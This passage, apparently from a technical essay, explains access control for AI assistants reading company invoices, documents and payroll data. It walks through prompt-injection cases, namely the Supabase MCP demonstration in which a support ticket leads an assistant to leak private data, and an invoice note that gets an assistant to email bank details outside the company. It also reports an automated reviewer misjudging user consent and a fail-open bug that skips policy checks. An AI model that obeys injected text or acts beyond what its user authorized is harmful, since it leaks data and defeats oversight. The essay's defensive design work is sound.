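The last line reads a name that the application has given the database. If the name is "dana", a query for every invoice in the company returns only those from her regions. An invoice without a region label stays hidden because the comparison can't be true. Hiding rows doesn't produce an error, so the assistant may present a partial list as "all overdue invoices".

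This rule covers *U*, the operations Dana may perform, but not the task, so the assistant still receives southern invoices if Dana may read them. The application can supply the task's region the same way it supplies her name, and the rule can require both, but someone has to build this.

A company could instead tell the model about the restriction and trust it to write queries that follow it. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) includes a small test of this, with 298 question-role pairs across five databases. DeepSeek-Coder violated the rules in 50.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8%. At the lower rate, about one of Dana's 40 calls would break the rule. Newer models may do better, but a row rule works whichever model wrote the query.

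Column-level security controls which fields an account can read. This command gives an account four columns of the invoice table:

```
GRANT SELECT (number, customer, amount, region)
ON invoices TO finance_mcp;
```

A query that selects the bank details column now fails, as does one that selects all columns. But the permission belongs to the database account, so Dana and the payments team get the same columns if they both work through "finance_mcp". The company can give the payments team a separate account, or create a view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table and can mask some fields. By default, though, PostgreSQL applies the row rules of the view's owner, who may be exempt from them, so a view meant to hide bank details could reveal every region's invoices.

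### Shared database connections

Opening a new database connection for every request is slow, so most servers keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. Dana's query might use connection 3, and a second later the server might use the same connection for Raj, who works on southern accounts. Both connect as "finance_mcp", so the row rule can tell them apart only by the name the server has set.

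If the server sets "dana" for the whole life of the connection and doesn't change it before Raj's query, that query runs with Dana's permissions. Dana's query can also run with someone else's permissions, because some pooling software assigns a connection for just one transaction, a group of database commands that succeed or fail together. The server might set Dana's name on connection 3, but her next query might run on connection 5, where another user's name is still set. This is the same kind of caller identity confusion that Huang and colleagues found in MCP servers.

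The server avoids both problems by setting the name inside each transaction:

```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.user_name = 'dana';
SELECT number, amount FROM invoices WHERE overdue;
COMMIT;
```

A name set with "SET LOCAL" lasts only until the transaction ends. If the server doesn't set a name for Raj, the rule matches no user and returns no invoices. Raj will complain about the empty page, which is a much better way to discover the mistake than showing him Dana's data.

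The server must take the name from the verified token, never from the model's arguments. It also must not let the model run arbitrary SQL on this connection, because a model that has read a malicious note could set the name to "raj" itself, and the database would accept it. If the assistant needs to write SQL freely, each user should have a separate database login whose permissions the query text can't change. Otherwise, the tool should accept only values, such as a region or an invoice number, and insert them safely into queries that a programmer wrote.

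### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, a team at General Analysis showed that row rules don't protect data from an AI assistant that uses a database account exempt from them. They used Supabase, a service for hosting PostgreSQL databases, with its MCP server and the code editor Cursor. An attacker submits a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When a developer later asks the assistant to look at recent tickets, it follows the instructions, uses the exempt account to read private data from elsewhere in the database, and writes the data into the ticket, where the attacker can see it.

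The database had row-level security, but the assistant connected with a credential called "service_role", which bypasses every row rule (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP doesn't bypass these rules, which "remain fully enforced", but acknowledges that the server in this case had higher privileges. The two claims are compatible because the database enforced its rules on ordinary accounts, and the assistant wasn't using one. Supabase also said that no case of a customer's data leaking through MCP had been reported.

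Giving the assistant the developer's own identity would have helped less than it might seem, because developers can often read the whole database. A credential that could only read the tickets table would have suited the request better. The attack could then have exposed only other tickets, and the attacker would have had no way to retrieve them through the database.

Supabase had already tried adding warnings to query results that told the model not to follow instructions in them, and had experimented with using a model to detect dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have blocked the write to the ticket, but it considers prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. Its strongest advice is to connect agents only to development databases or anonymised data. That is sensible for someone building an application,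 but Dana's summary has to be based on the real invoices.

### Document search and the missing results

Dana's assistant may also need contracts and letters about late payments. Many applications find these through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and gives the best matches to the model. The software splits documents into passages, converts each into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Closeness doesn't depend on permissions, so the search needs a separate way to exclude passages Dana isn't allowed to read.

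*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce permissions on indexed passages. The index can store permissions with each passage and filter during the search, the application can filter the results afterwards, or the company can keep separate indexes for different groups. The book describes filtering afterwards as the easiest to build but the weakest, because the index has already released the forbidden passage and one faulty filter could let it reach the model. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) also calls filtering afterwards a pitfall, because the data has already leaked into the application. OpenFGA requires only that filtering happen before the model sees the text, so filtering either during or after the search can satisfy it.

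Filtering afterwards can also leave too few results. If the search fetches *n* passages and Dana may read a fraction *p* of them, about *np* remain. With 10 passages and a fifth readable, that is 2. To fill *k* places, the search must fetch about

*n* = *k* / *p* = 10 / 0.2 = 50

This assumes that whether Dana may read a passage is independent of how relevant it is. Even then, 50 is enough only on average. By the binomial distribution, about 44% of such searches would yield fewer than 10 readable passages. Fetching 75 would reduce that to about 5%.

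The independence assumption often fails. If Dana asks about northern invoices, she can probably read most of the closest passages, and fetching 50 is wasteful. If she asks about executive pay, the closest 50 may all belong to the personnel department, leaving no results after filtering. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which studies how to hide possibly poisoned documents, gives the exact condition for a shortfall. A search that fetches α times as many passages as it needs returns too few when the hidden share exceeds 1 − 1/α, so fetching five times as many fails when more than 80% are hidden. The worst searches matter more than the average, which can be good even when some questions get almost no answer.

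Many vector indexes make it difficult to filter during the search. They link each passage to its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the best match. If the search can't pass through forbidden passages, it may never reach a permitted one beyond them.

### Measured accuracy and speed

Row-level security doesn't solve this problem, even though it works inside the database. Zhong and colleagues treat it as a filter after the vector search, because PostgreSQL finds similar passages before it applies the row rule. They tested an alternative, HoneyBee, which divides the collection into overlapping indexes by role. The test used a million Wikipedia paragraphs and artificial permissions for 1,000 users. When roles were hierarchical and users could read 3.6% of the documents on average, HoneyBee answered queries up to six times as fast as row-level security and used 1.4 times the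 storage. With randomly assigned permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage.

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) divides the collection more finely, by the exact combination of roles that may read each passage. Where an index still contains forbidden passages, it multiplies the search size by the ratio of all passages to readable ones. For Dana, this ratio is five, which gives the same 50 passages as above. The paper's main method was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee on three datasets.

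Han and colleagues also tested questions about data outside the user's permissions. Their method found at least 99% of the correct readable results, compared with 90% to 93% for filtering a single large index and less than 40% for one method that filters during the search. Separate indexes aren't always worthwhile, and they switched to one index with a filter for users who could read more than 80% of the collection.

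In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), searches without permission limits put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts, the sets of text assembled for the model. Every method that enforced permissions kept these items out, including one that filtered after the search. Checking permissions before ranking found as many permitted items as filtering afterwards, but the test was easy for the later filter, which always had 20 results to work with and only eight distractors to remove, so it never ran short.

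A correct filter after the search can therefore keep forbidden text from the model, and the remaining risk is a bug in the filter. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in application code that separated different customers' documents, and two of 1,000 queries leaked data. None leaked when a single PostgreSQL query did both the search and the filtering. For searches limited by customer and category, the single query was also faster, taking 0.46 milliseconds instead of 1.77.

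The leak rate mostly reflects the bugs Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate, and the collection had only 50,000 documents. They also claim that with their design no filter "can be forgotten", but their sample query includes the permission test itself, so a programmer could leave it out of the next query. A row-level policy on the table would justify the claim much better, because it applies even to queries written by programmers who don't know about it.

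Some products use a language model to judge whether a passage suits the user's role. *ARBITER* (2025) reached 85% accuracy with this approach on synthetic data, and an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 0.89. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for document retrieval. In the same survey, another filter, meant to protect confidential projects, caught only 74% of what it should have when questions didn't name the project. A model may help label documents that have no permissions, but it is a poor choice for enforcing permissions that are already recorded.

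### Permissions copied into an index

An index that filters by permission needs its own copy of each document's permissions. Microsoft engineers describe a project in which software copied documents and their permissions from SharePoint, a document storage service, into a search index. Someone who lost access to a document in SharePoint could still find its contents through the index until the software next ran. The customer accepted a limited delay. The engineers suggest updating the index more often for sensitive material, or having SharePoint trigger an update whenever permissions change.

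A search service can use current group memberships even when its stored document permissions are out of date. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a service that builds a filter from the user's token and group memberships at each search, then compares it with the permissions saved in the index. If Dana's manager removes her from the northern finance group, the service can exclude the group's documents from her next search. But if someone removes the whole group from a contract's permissions, Dana can still find the contract until the index is next updated. A company that manages access through group membership will therefore see changes take effect sooner than one that edits each document's permissions.

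The filter also depends on the application identifying the user. Early preview versions of the service returned every document if the application supplied its own key and no user token. In November 2025, Microsoft changed this so that such a search omits protected documents. If the service can't evaluate permissions, for example because the system that holds group memberships is unavailable, it returns an error rather than a partly filtered list. The service supports copying up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that.

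*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines a filter in the index with a second filter after the search, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. The second filter is most useful if it checks SharePoint's current permissions instead of the saved copy that the first filter uses. It only has to check the passages that the search returned, and it can remove a contract that Dana lost access to this morning. If she gained access to a contract this morning, though, the first filter has already excluded it and the second can't restore it.

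## How current a decision is and what checking every request costs

A server can check all 40 of Dana's calls and still return invoices that her manager has forbidden her to see, because the checks may rely on outdated information. Fetching newer information takes time and makes the server dependent on other systems.

### Old facts behind a new check

Suppose again that Dana's manager withdraws her access to the northern region at minute 5, after 17 calls. What happens to the other 23 calls depends on where the decision point gets Dana's list of regions.

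If the authorization server wrote the list into her token, the list is as old as the token, and all 23 calls succeed.

If the decision point looks up her regions in the personnel directory, it will probably keep a copy to save time. Say each copy lasts 30 seconds and the latest one dates from 4:59. The decision point then uses the old list until 5:29, and the assistant's calls at 5:06 and 5:24 both succeed. Because the calls are 18 seconds apart, at most two can fall within the 30 seconds. At ten invoices per call, that is 20 operations instead of 230.

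The system may also save decisions. Saving them by invoice number would achieve little, since the assistant rarely opens the same invoice twice, but a saved answer to "may Dana read northern invoices?" could serve the whole task. If that answer lasts another 30 seconds, the delays add up. The decision point could make a new decision at 5:24 from the list it copied at 4:59, save it, and reuse it at 5:42. In general, the longest delay is

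*D* = *d*(record) + *d*(copy) + *d*(decision)

where *d*(record) is the time the manager's change takes to reach the directory, and the other two terms are the lifetimes of the copied attribute and the saved decision. The first term is easy to overlook. If the personnel department updates the directory overnight, the assistant will finish all 40 calls hours before the change arrives, even if the server looks up Dana's regions every time.

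| Where the old fact sits | Calls that succeed after minute 5 |
|---|---|
| In a 60-minute token | 23 |
| In a directory that changes overnight | 23 |
| In a 30-second copy of her regions | At most 2 |
| In a 30-second copy and a 30-second saved decision | At most 3 |
| Nowhere, because each call reads an up-to-date record | 0 |

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, treats a saved decision as valid only while the policy version and the relevant state stay the same. This limits a cache more exactly than a fixed lifetime does, but the system has to detect when the state changes, which is hard when another department's directory holds it.

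MCP's July 2026 revision added another way for clients to use old data. Servers now attach a lifetime ("ttlMs") to lists and to the results of reading a resource, along with a "cacheScope" that controls whether users may share the saved copy. A client that reuses a saved invoice doesn't contact the server, so the server has no request to check. Nwodo and Garg also warn that if the list of tools depends on a user's permissions, an overly broad scope can leak one customer's list to another.

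### Sending changes to the server

With a short cache lifetime, the server has to check repeatedly for changes. The directory could instead notify the server when something changes. The OpenID Foundation approved final standards for this in 2025. The Shared Signals Framework covers delivery of the notices, called security event tokens, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what they can report. Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote CAEP, writes that the work took more than six years.

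Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define events for a revoked session, a changed password or other credential, a device that no longer meets company rules, and a change in risk level, among others. The event that suits Dana best is "token-claims-change", which gives the new value of something in her token. Its main part might look like this:

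```
"token-claims-change": {
  "event_timestamp": 1764950700,
  "claims": { "regions": ["south", "east"] }
}
```

The invoicing service could then deny her next northern request and keep answering requests for the south. A "session-revoked" event, by contrast, would end all of her assistant's work. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) includes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but not for changed claims, so a buyer should check which events a product supports.

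Delivery is asynchronous, so a notice can arrive late. Each message has an issue time and can also give the time of the change, which lets the receiver measure part of the delay. In the specification's sample messages, which are only illustrations, the two times are 168 seconds apart, long enough for nine of Dana's calls. A server that receives events should still let its saved facts expire, because expiry limits how long it can use outdated facts if a notice is late or lost.

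### How Zanzibar protects new data

Google's permission system, Zanzibar, has the same problem on a much larger scale, with copies of its permissions in more than 30 locations. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers and then asks Charlie to add new text. If Bob's request reaches a copy that doesn't yet include Alice's change, he can read what Charlie wrote.

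Always using the latest permissions would prevent this, but it would require slow communication between distant data centres. Zanzibar instead ties the permissions to the age of the document. When Charlie saves his text, the application asks Zanzibar to authorize the edit and receives a "zookie", a token that contains a timestamp. The application stores the zookie with the text and sends it along when Bob tries to open the document. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the zookie:

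*T*(removal) < *T*(new text) ≤ *T*(check)

The check therefore has to account for Bob's removal. This works because Google's database gives a later timestamp to any change that follows from an earlier one, wherever in the world they happen.

This method doesn't guarantee instant revocation. If Dana's company used it, she couldn't read a northern invoice created after she lost access. But last week's invoices would have older zookies, so Zanzibar could briefly use older permissions and let her read them. An application can prevent this by sending the zookie from the removal of her access with every later check, but it must then also distribute that zookie to every server that handles Dana's requests.

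Google accepts this limit because it makes most checks fast. Pang and colleagues report that requests with zookies more than ten seconds old, which nearby copies can usually answer, outnumber fresher ones by about 100 to one. Zanzibar also rounds the time of each check up to a whole second or ten seconds, so many checks can share saved results.

### Between the check and the effect

An authorization decision based on current facts can become outdated before the action is carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent. The system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and queues it. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A worker that treats everything in the queue as approved would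 submit the order anyway. In Shajari's design, the approval carries its version number, so the enforcement point in front of the broker rejects the order and requires a complete new authorization under version 42.

The new evidence in this example might be that markets have become more volatile since the agent's tests, so those tests no longer justify the old limit. A system that cancels approvals only when an administrator changes a rule would leave this approval in place, because nobody has changed a rule.

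Shajari calls the version an "authority epoch". It advances only when the agent's overall authority changes, which may not happen when a manager withdraws approval for a single order. The design therefore has an optional second version number for the facts behind a particular approval.

Comparing version numbers still leaves a small gap, because the version could change just after the comparison. To close it, the system has to compare and act in one step, for example with a database transaction that records a payment only if the version is still 41. This is possible when one database holds both the version and the payment, but when an outside bank makes the payment, a short gap will probably remain. Shajari tested the rejection of outdated orders with a simulated broker but didn't evaluate these stronger guarantees.

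The same danger arises outside trading. Shajari cites an OWASP example in which an agent gets authorization for a purchase, someone lowers the user's spending limit, and the purchase still goes through on the earlier token. For Dana's invoices, the gap between the check and the action is tiny because the server returns each invoice right after the check. If the assistant scheduled the summary to be emailed at five o'clock, the mail service would need to check again then.

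### Checks during use

A long operation can also stop being justified before it finishes. Usage control, a model that Park and Sandhu developed in the early 2000s, therefore extends authorization over the whole period of use. Shajari credits it in particular with the ideas that attributes can change during use and that the system can re-evaluate a decision during that time.

Suppose a single call exports 10,000 invoices and takes ten minutes. An ordinary check happens once, before the export begins. Under usage control, the system checks the rule again when Dana's regions change, or every few seconds, and can stop the export partway. It can also treat the number of invoices sent so far as an attribute with a limit.

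Dana's 40 short calls get much of this benefit without special software, because the server can check authorization again at each call. A company can therefore approximate usage control by limiting how much one call may return. A cap of ten invoices per call is far easier to build than an export that software can interrupt safely.

Stopping the next call doesn't remove the data the assistant has already read. By minute 5, the model's input may contain the contents of 170 invoices. If Dana is no longer allowed to see any of them, the application also has to discard those contents, and it may have to restart the summary.

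### Measured latencies

Published figures for how long a check takes range from 78 nanoseconds to 92 milliseconds, a factor of more than a million, mainly because they measure different things.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) and *Cedar* (2024), a paper about Amazon's policy language, timed rule evaluation with all data already in memory. *AgentWall* (2026), a guard for agents on a personal computer, timed its local policy check in nine tests. *aiAuthZ* included two encrypted database writes in its figure, but the figure is so low that the writes probably didn't wait for a disk. Uchibeke timed decisions from a cloud service. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) timed the full trip on one laptop, including a database write for the audit record. Zanzibar's figures come from Google's live traffic in December 2018, so they are mainly of historical interest.

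| Source | Time per decision | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Control Protocol* | 78 to 832 nanoseconds | Decision logic only |
| *Cedar* | 4 to 11 microseconds (median) | Policy evaluation, for two sample applications |
| *aiAuthZ* | 6 to 30 microseconds | Local gateway decision with two database writes |
| *AgentWall* | 198 microseconds (average) | Local policy check |
| Pang and colleagues | 3 ms (median), 20 ms (99th percentile) | Zanzibar's servers, at the week's peaks |
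| Shaw, inside the agent's program | 39.5 ms (median) | Full trip with an audit write |
| Uchibeke | 53 ms (median) | Cloud service |
| Shaw, at an MCP gateway | 91.8 ms (median) | Full trip with an audit write and the gateway's own work |

The Cedar paper also compares policy engines on three sample applications. Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent. The comparison with OpenFGA somewhat favours Cedar, because OpenFGA's in-memory storage is meant mainly for debugging and its developers haven't optimised it. The timings exclude fetching data and handling web requests. In a test modelled on Google Drive, Rego's median time rose to 0.676 milliseconds as the number of users and documents grew, while Cedar's stayed at about 0.005. A company that calls its decision point over a network would hardly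 notice this difference.

### What the simple sum leaves out

Nwodo and Garg argue that a decision has to arrive within single-digit milliseconds, or teams will find ways around the check. Five milliseconds also seems realistic for the extra hop. *Cartograph* (2026), which describes a gateway for MCP tools, measured about that much added time per call, although its figure covers the gateway's wrapper and not an authorization decision. At five milliseconds, checking each of Dana's calls adds

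40 × 5 ms = 200 ms = 0.2 s

to a task that takes 720 seconds, or about 0.03%. Even at Shaw's gateway figure, the total is 3.7 seconds, or half a percent. Dana wouldn't notice either.

This total applies only if the decision point already has the facts. If it has to look up Dana's regions, the invoice's label and the task's status one after another, the lookups can take longer than the decision. *Agent Control Protocol* gives one to five milliseconds for a PostgreSQL query. At five milliseconds each, three lookups lengthen a check from 5 to 20 milliseconds and bring the total for 40 calls to 0.8 seconds.

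The number of checks matters much more. At five milliseconds each, separate checks on all 400 operations would take two seconds, which is still tolerable. But suppose the assistant asks for the ten largest overdue invoices, and the software calls the decision point for each of 100,000 rows before ranking them. Those checks would take 500 seconds, more than eight minutes. A system that searches large collections therefore needs to apply the rule inside the database or index, or at least send its checks in batches.

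Slow answers also become more common when one result depends on many checks. If 1% of checks are slow and a search runs 100 of them at the same time, the chance that at least one is slow is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

assuming that slow checks occur independently. Pang and colleagues note that one set of search results often needs tens to hundreds of checks, which is why they worked so hard on Zanzibar's slowest responses. Its 99.9th percentile was still 93 milliseconds, about 30 times the median.

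### When no decision arrives

If every call needs a decision, an outage of the decision point stops every agent. A service available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% over three years. They explain that Google's services would have to deny their users access if Zanzibar did not return a decision.

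An enforcement point fails closed if it refuses requests when it gets no decision, and fails open if it lets them through. Failing closed protects the data but stops the work. Failing open lets the work continue but leaves the data unprotected, which gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage.

In June 2025, Google had a major outage of this kind. Service Control, a system that checks requests to Google's programming interfaces against quotas and other policies, received a policy change with blank fields. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the change spread around the world "within seconds" and made the software crash repeatedly. The outage affected more than 60 products, including Gmail and Google Drive, and Google afterwards promised to make Service Control fail open, as Cyber Security News reported. Fast distribution helps a company revoke access quickly,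 but here it spread a faulty policy everywhere before anyone could stop it.

Failing open makes sense for a quota, because a customer who briefly exceeds one does little harm, but it's much riskier for permissions. Uchibeke's system fails closed unless an operator changes the setting. Shaw's fails open by default, even for roles that are supposed to enforce the policy, and he recommends that operators change this.

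Shaw also found a bug that could put an agent in the fail-open path without any outage. In the version of his system that checks a coding agent's tool calls, the software couldn't process whole-number arguments of 2⁵³ or more and never queried the decision point. In one example, the policy allowed at most 100 search results and the call requested 10³⁰. A session that failed closed refused the call but didn't record a decision, while one that failed open didn't stop the call and only increased a counter. Shaw demonstrated this with a simulated decision point and no real coding agent, so it isn't certain that the call would have run. But an attacker who can influence a model's arguments could probably get it to write a large number.

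A company can choose different settings for different operations. If the decision point is down for a minute, the invoicing service might let Dana's assistant keep reading northern invoices based on a decision it received within the last minute, but refuse to send mail or release bank details. The assistant should also tell Dana which invoices it couldn't read.

### Human approval and fatigue

Asking a person is the slowest check. If Dana needed five seconds to read and answer each prompt, 40 prompts would take 200 seconds, a thousand times as long as the automated checks. If she were in a meeting, the assistant would have to wait for her. People also get worse at checking the more prompts they answer.

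The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

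In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own work was at risk. This could explain part of the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell as the number of prompts grew.

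Many users also replace approval for each operation with approval for a whole session. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that requires approval for every call may therefore have less protection than one that rarely requires it.

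In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The sample was small and Anthropic has since changed the system, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The first version of auto mode sorted actions by risk. Reading and editing files inside the project needed no review, and the model checked most other actions. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompted the user. Similarly, the policy could decide all 40 of Dana's reads, and the system could prompt her only before the assistant does something she can't undo, such as emailing the summary outside the company. The prompt should show the recipient and the attachment.

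There is some evidence that people pay more attention to such questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are at least reading them.

Approval can also become outdated. If Dana approves an email at minute 8 and the assistant then changes the recipient, her approval shouldn't cover the new version. The system should tie each approval to the exact recipient and contents, give it a short lifetime, and cancel it after one use. In Shaw's system, the decision point uses up a required approval when it permits the call, so the assistant can't send a second message with the same approval.

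## What a series of permitted requests can still give away

An approval tied to a message's exact recipient and contents controls that message well, but most requests are never reviewed by a person. Software checks them one at a time, and each request can satisfy the policy even when the series as a whole reveals something the company meant to protect.

### Reading bank details, then sending mail

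Suppose Dana is covering for a colleague on the payments team, so the company now lets her and her AI assistant read bank details. She asks the assistant to check the bank details on the northern region's overdue invoices and email a summary to her manager. Finance staff write to customers every day, so the mail policy also allows outside addresses.

In the notes field of invoice 1041, a stranger has written an instruction to send the bank details to an address outside the company. The assistant reads the note at minute 3, reads the bank details at minute 4 and mails them out at minute 6. The policy permits the first call because the invoice is northern and the task is open, the second because Dana and the assistant may both see bank details, and the third because finance staff may send outside mail. None of the three decisions depends on whether the message contains what the second call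 returned or whether a stranger's text prompted it.

This is why Surapani and colleagues recommend checks that take earlier calls into account. They classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, with the assistant as the confused deputy. Filtering out suspicious text helps, but even a perfect filter would only establish that the text is there, not whether the email is authorized. Real filters also miss some attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 2% of hidden instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who plants 100 of them gets at least one through with a probability of

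1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

### Two totals and one salary

The other case can happen without an attacker. Dana's department has eight people, and her assistant may request salary totals for a budget but not individual salaries. The payroll system rejects requests for totals that cover fewer than five people.

The assistant asks for the total for the whole department and gets 640,000. It then asks for the total for everyone who has worked there for more than a year, which covers seven people, and gets 548,000. Both requests satisfy the rule, but

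640,000 − 548,000 = 92,000

is the salary of the one person who joined this year. Dana may only have asked how much the department's costs have grown, and the assistant could put the figure in its answer without any intention of revealing a salary.

### Tallam's case for authorizing the workflow

In May 2026, Tallam argued that authorization has to cover the whole workflow, and that this would remain true even if nobody could trick a model with hidden instructions. Tallam represents a workflow as a graph in which each point is an action, such as retrieving or combining data, and each arrow shows where data goes next. If the agent makes permitted accesses to sources *d*₁ to *d*ⱼ and combines them, the result is

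*r* = *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ)

Being allowed to read each *d* doesn't mean the person may have *r*. In the salary case, *f* is a subtraction that anyone can inspect, but in an agent it is a language model, and nobody has specified what it will derive from its input. The agent may also find new sources as it works, and the person who reads the answer may not know which sources contributed to it. Tallam wants policies to state which combinations a person may receive, and the system to check those policies before it returns the answer.

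The evidence that a series of permitted requests can give away protected information is uneven. Tallam cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. Tallam also cites a demonstration in which agents with web search identified people from anonymised interviews, and describes three faults in a production system. In one, a gateway failed to tie a user's session to a workspace and silently gave the user wider access. These faults are good evidence that permissions can go wrong without an attacker, but none involved inferring information from combined data. Tallam concedes that the inference problem has no general solution.

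Surapani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rating ten families of mechanism against seven requirements. The only requirement on which no family scored better than "partial" was limiting what an agent learns overall to what its task needs. They found no mechanism in the literature they reviewed that limits cumulative use of information based on the original task, but they note that this doesn't prove none exists.

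### Older answers to the same problem

Researchers have worked on both of Dana's cases for decades, although mostly with separate tools.

The Brewer-Nash model, from 1989, deals with consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any bank's files, but after opening them she can't open the files of that bank's competitors. The model also restricts writing, so that she can't copy one client's secrets into another client's records. Her permissions depend on what she has already read, as the bank details case requires. A company could apply the same rule to bank details and outside mail, so that an agent that reads the bank details loses access to outside mail. The model doesn't help with the salary case, because both totals come from the same payroll data and there is no competitor's file to block.

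Query auditing deals with the salary directly. The payroll system keeps a list of the totals it has released, and refuses a new one if the list would then reveal someone's pay. Comparing totals in pairs isn't enough. Suppose the system has released totals for Ana and Ben, for Ben and Carl, and for Ana and Carl. No two of these reveal a salary, but

(Ana + Ben) + (Ana + Carl) − (Ben + Carl) = 2 × Ana

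The auditor therefore has to treat every released total as an equation and check whether the equations together determine any one person's salary. In Dana's case, it would release the total of 640,000 and refuse the total of 548,000.

Query auditing works for a fixed table of numbers and a known kind of question. It can't stop the assistant from mailing out bank details that Dana is allowed to see, because nothing has to be inferred. It also fails if Dana asks for one total, her colleague Raj asks for the other, and the auditor keeps a separate list for each of them. A shared list would catch this, but then Dana's question on Monday could prevent Raj from getting an ordinary total on Tuesday. Surapani and colleagues add that query auditing doesn't carry over directly to agents, which combine varied material from many tools, such as calendars and emails.

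Attribute-based rules can use history as well. Tallam objects that ABAC treats each access independently. This is a fair description of most ABAC policies, but it isn't a limit of the method. The decision function can take the task's history *h* as one more input:

permit if and only if *f*(*s*, *o*, *a*, *e*, *h*) = true

A company can do this in an existing policy language if it has software that records *h* reliably and a policy author who knows which past events matter. For the bank details, *h* needs to contain only one yes-or-no fact. For the salaries, *h* would have to contain every group whose total salary the system has released, and an auditor would have to solve the equations and pass its answer to the decision point.

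### A rule that remembers what the task has read

To Dana's task record, the company adds a field called "readRestricted", which starts as false. When the policy permits a read of bank details, the enforcement point sets the field to true and only then releases the data. If it did this in the opposite order, the assistant could send a mail call in the gap. The rule for mail then consults the field:

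```
permit (
    principal in Team::"finance",
    action == Action::"sendMail",
    resource is Mailbox
)
when {
    context.task.open &&
    (context.allRecipientsInternal ||
     !context.task.readRestricted)
};
```

A finance task may send mail inside the company at any time, but outside it only if the task hasn't read restricted data. As with the region label, a missing field leads to a denial.

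| Step | Each request alone | With the task record |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1041 and its note, minute 3 | Permit | Permit |
| Read bank details, minute 4 | Permit | Permit, and set the field to true |
| Mail bank details to an outside address, minute 6 | Permit | Deny |
| Mail the summary to Dana's manager, minute 11 | Permit | Permit |

The rule stops the theft, and Dana's manager still gets the summary. But suppose that on Thursday Dana asks the assistant to look up the bank details on an invoice to Meridian, a customer, and include them in a payment reminder to Meridian. The rule blocks the email, even though Meridian already has these details on its copy of the invoice. For the rest of the task, the rule would also block a reminder to any other customer, even if the reminder contained no bank details.

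The company could exempt known customers, but the attacker may be one. If Meridian were the attacker, it could request other customers' bank details in an invoice note, and the exemption would let the assistant send them. Surapani and colleagues instead suggest that an agent that has read untrusted content should need new authorization before it can write or send anything. Almost every invoice has a notes field that an outsider could have influenced, so Dana's assistant would need that authorization from its first invoice onwards.

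### Labels that travel with the data

The task record shows only that the assistant has read some restricted data. To tell a proper reminder from a theft, the system has to track whose data is in the message. Information-flow control does this by labeling data and copying the labels to whatever a program derives from that data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a system from Microsoft with two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. If a text combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read it. Suppose Meridian may see its own bank details and Orbis, another customer, may see its own. For a message that contains both, the label is

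{Dana, payments team, Meridian} ∩ {Dana, payments team, Orbis} = {Dana, payments team}

Fides permits a message only if every recipient is on the list, so Meridian can get a reminder with its own details but not one that includes Orbis's. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A second rule lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data led to it.

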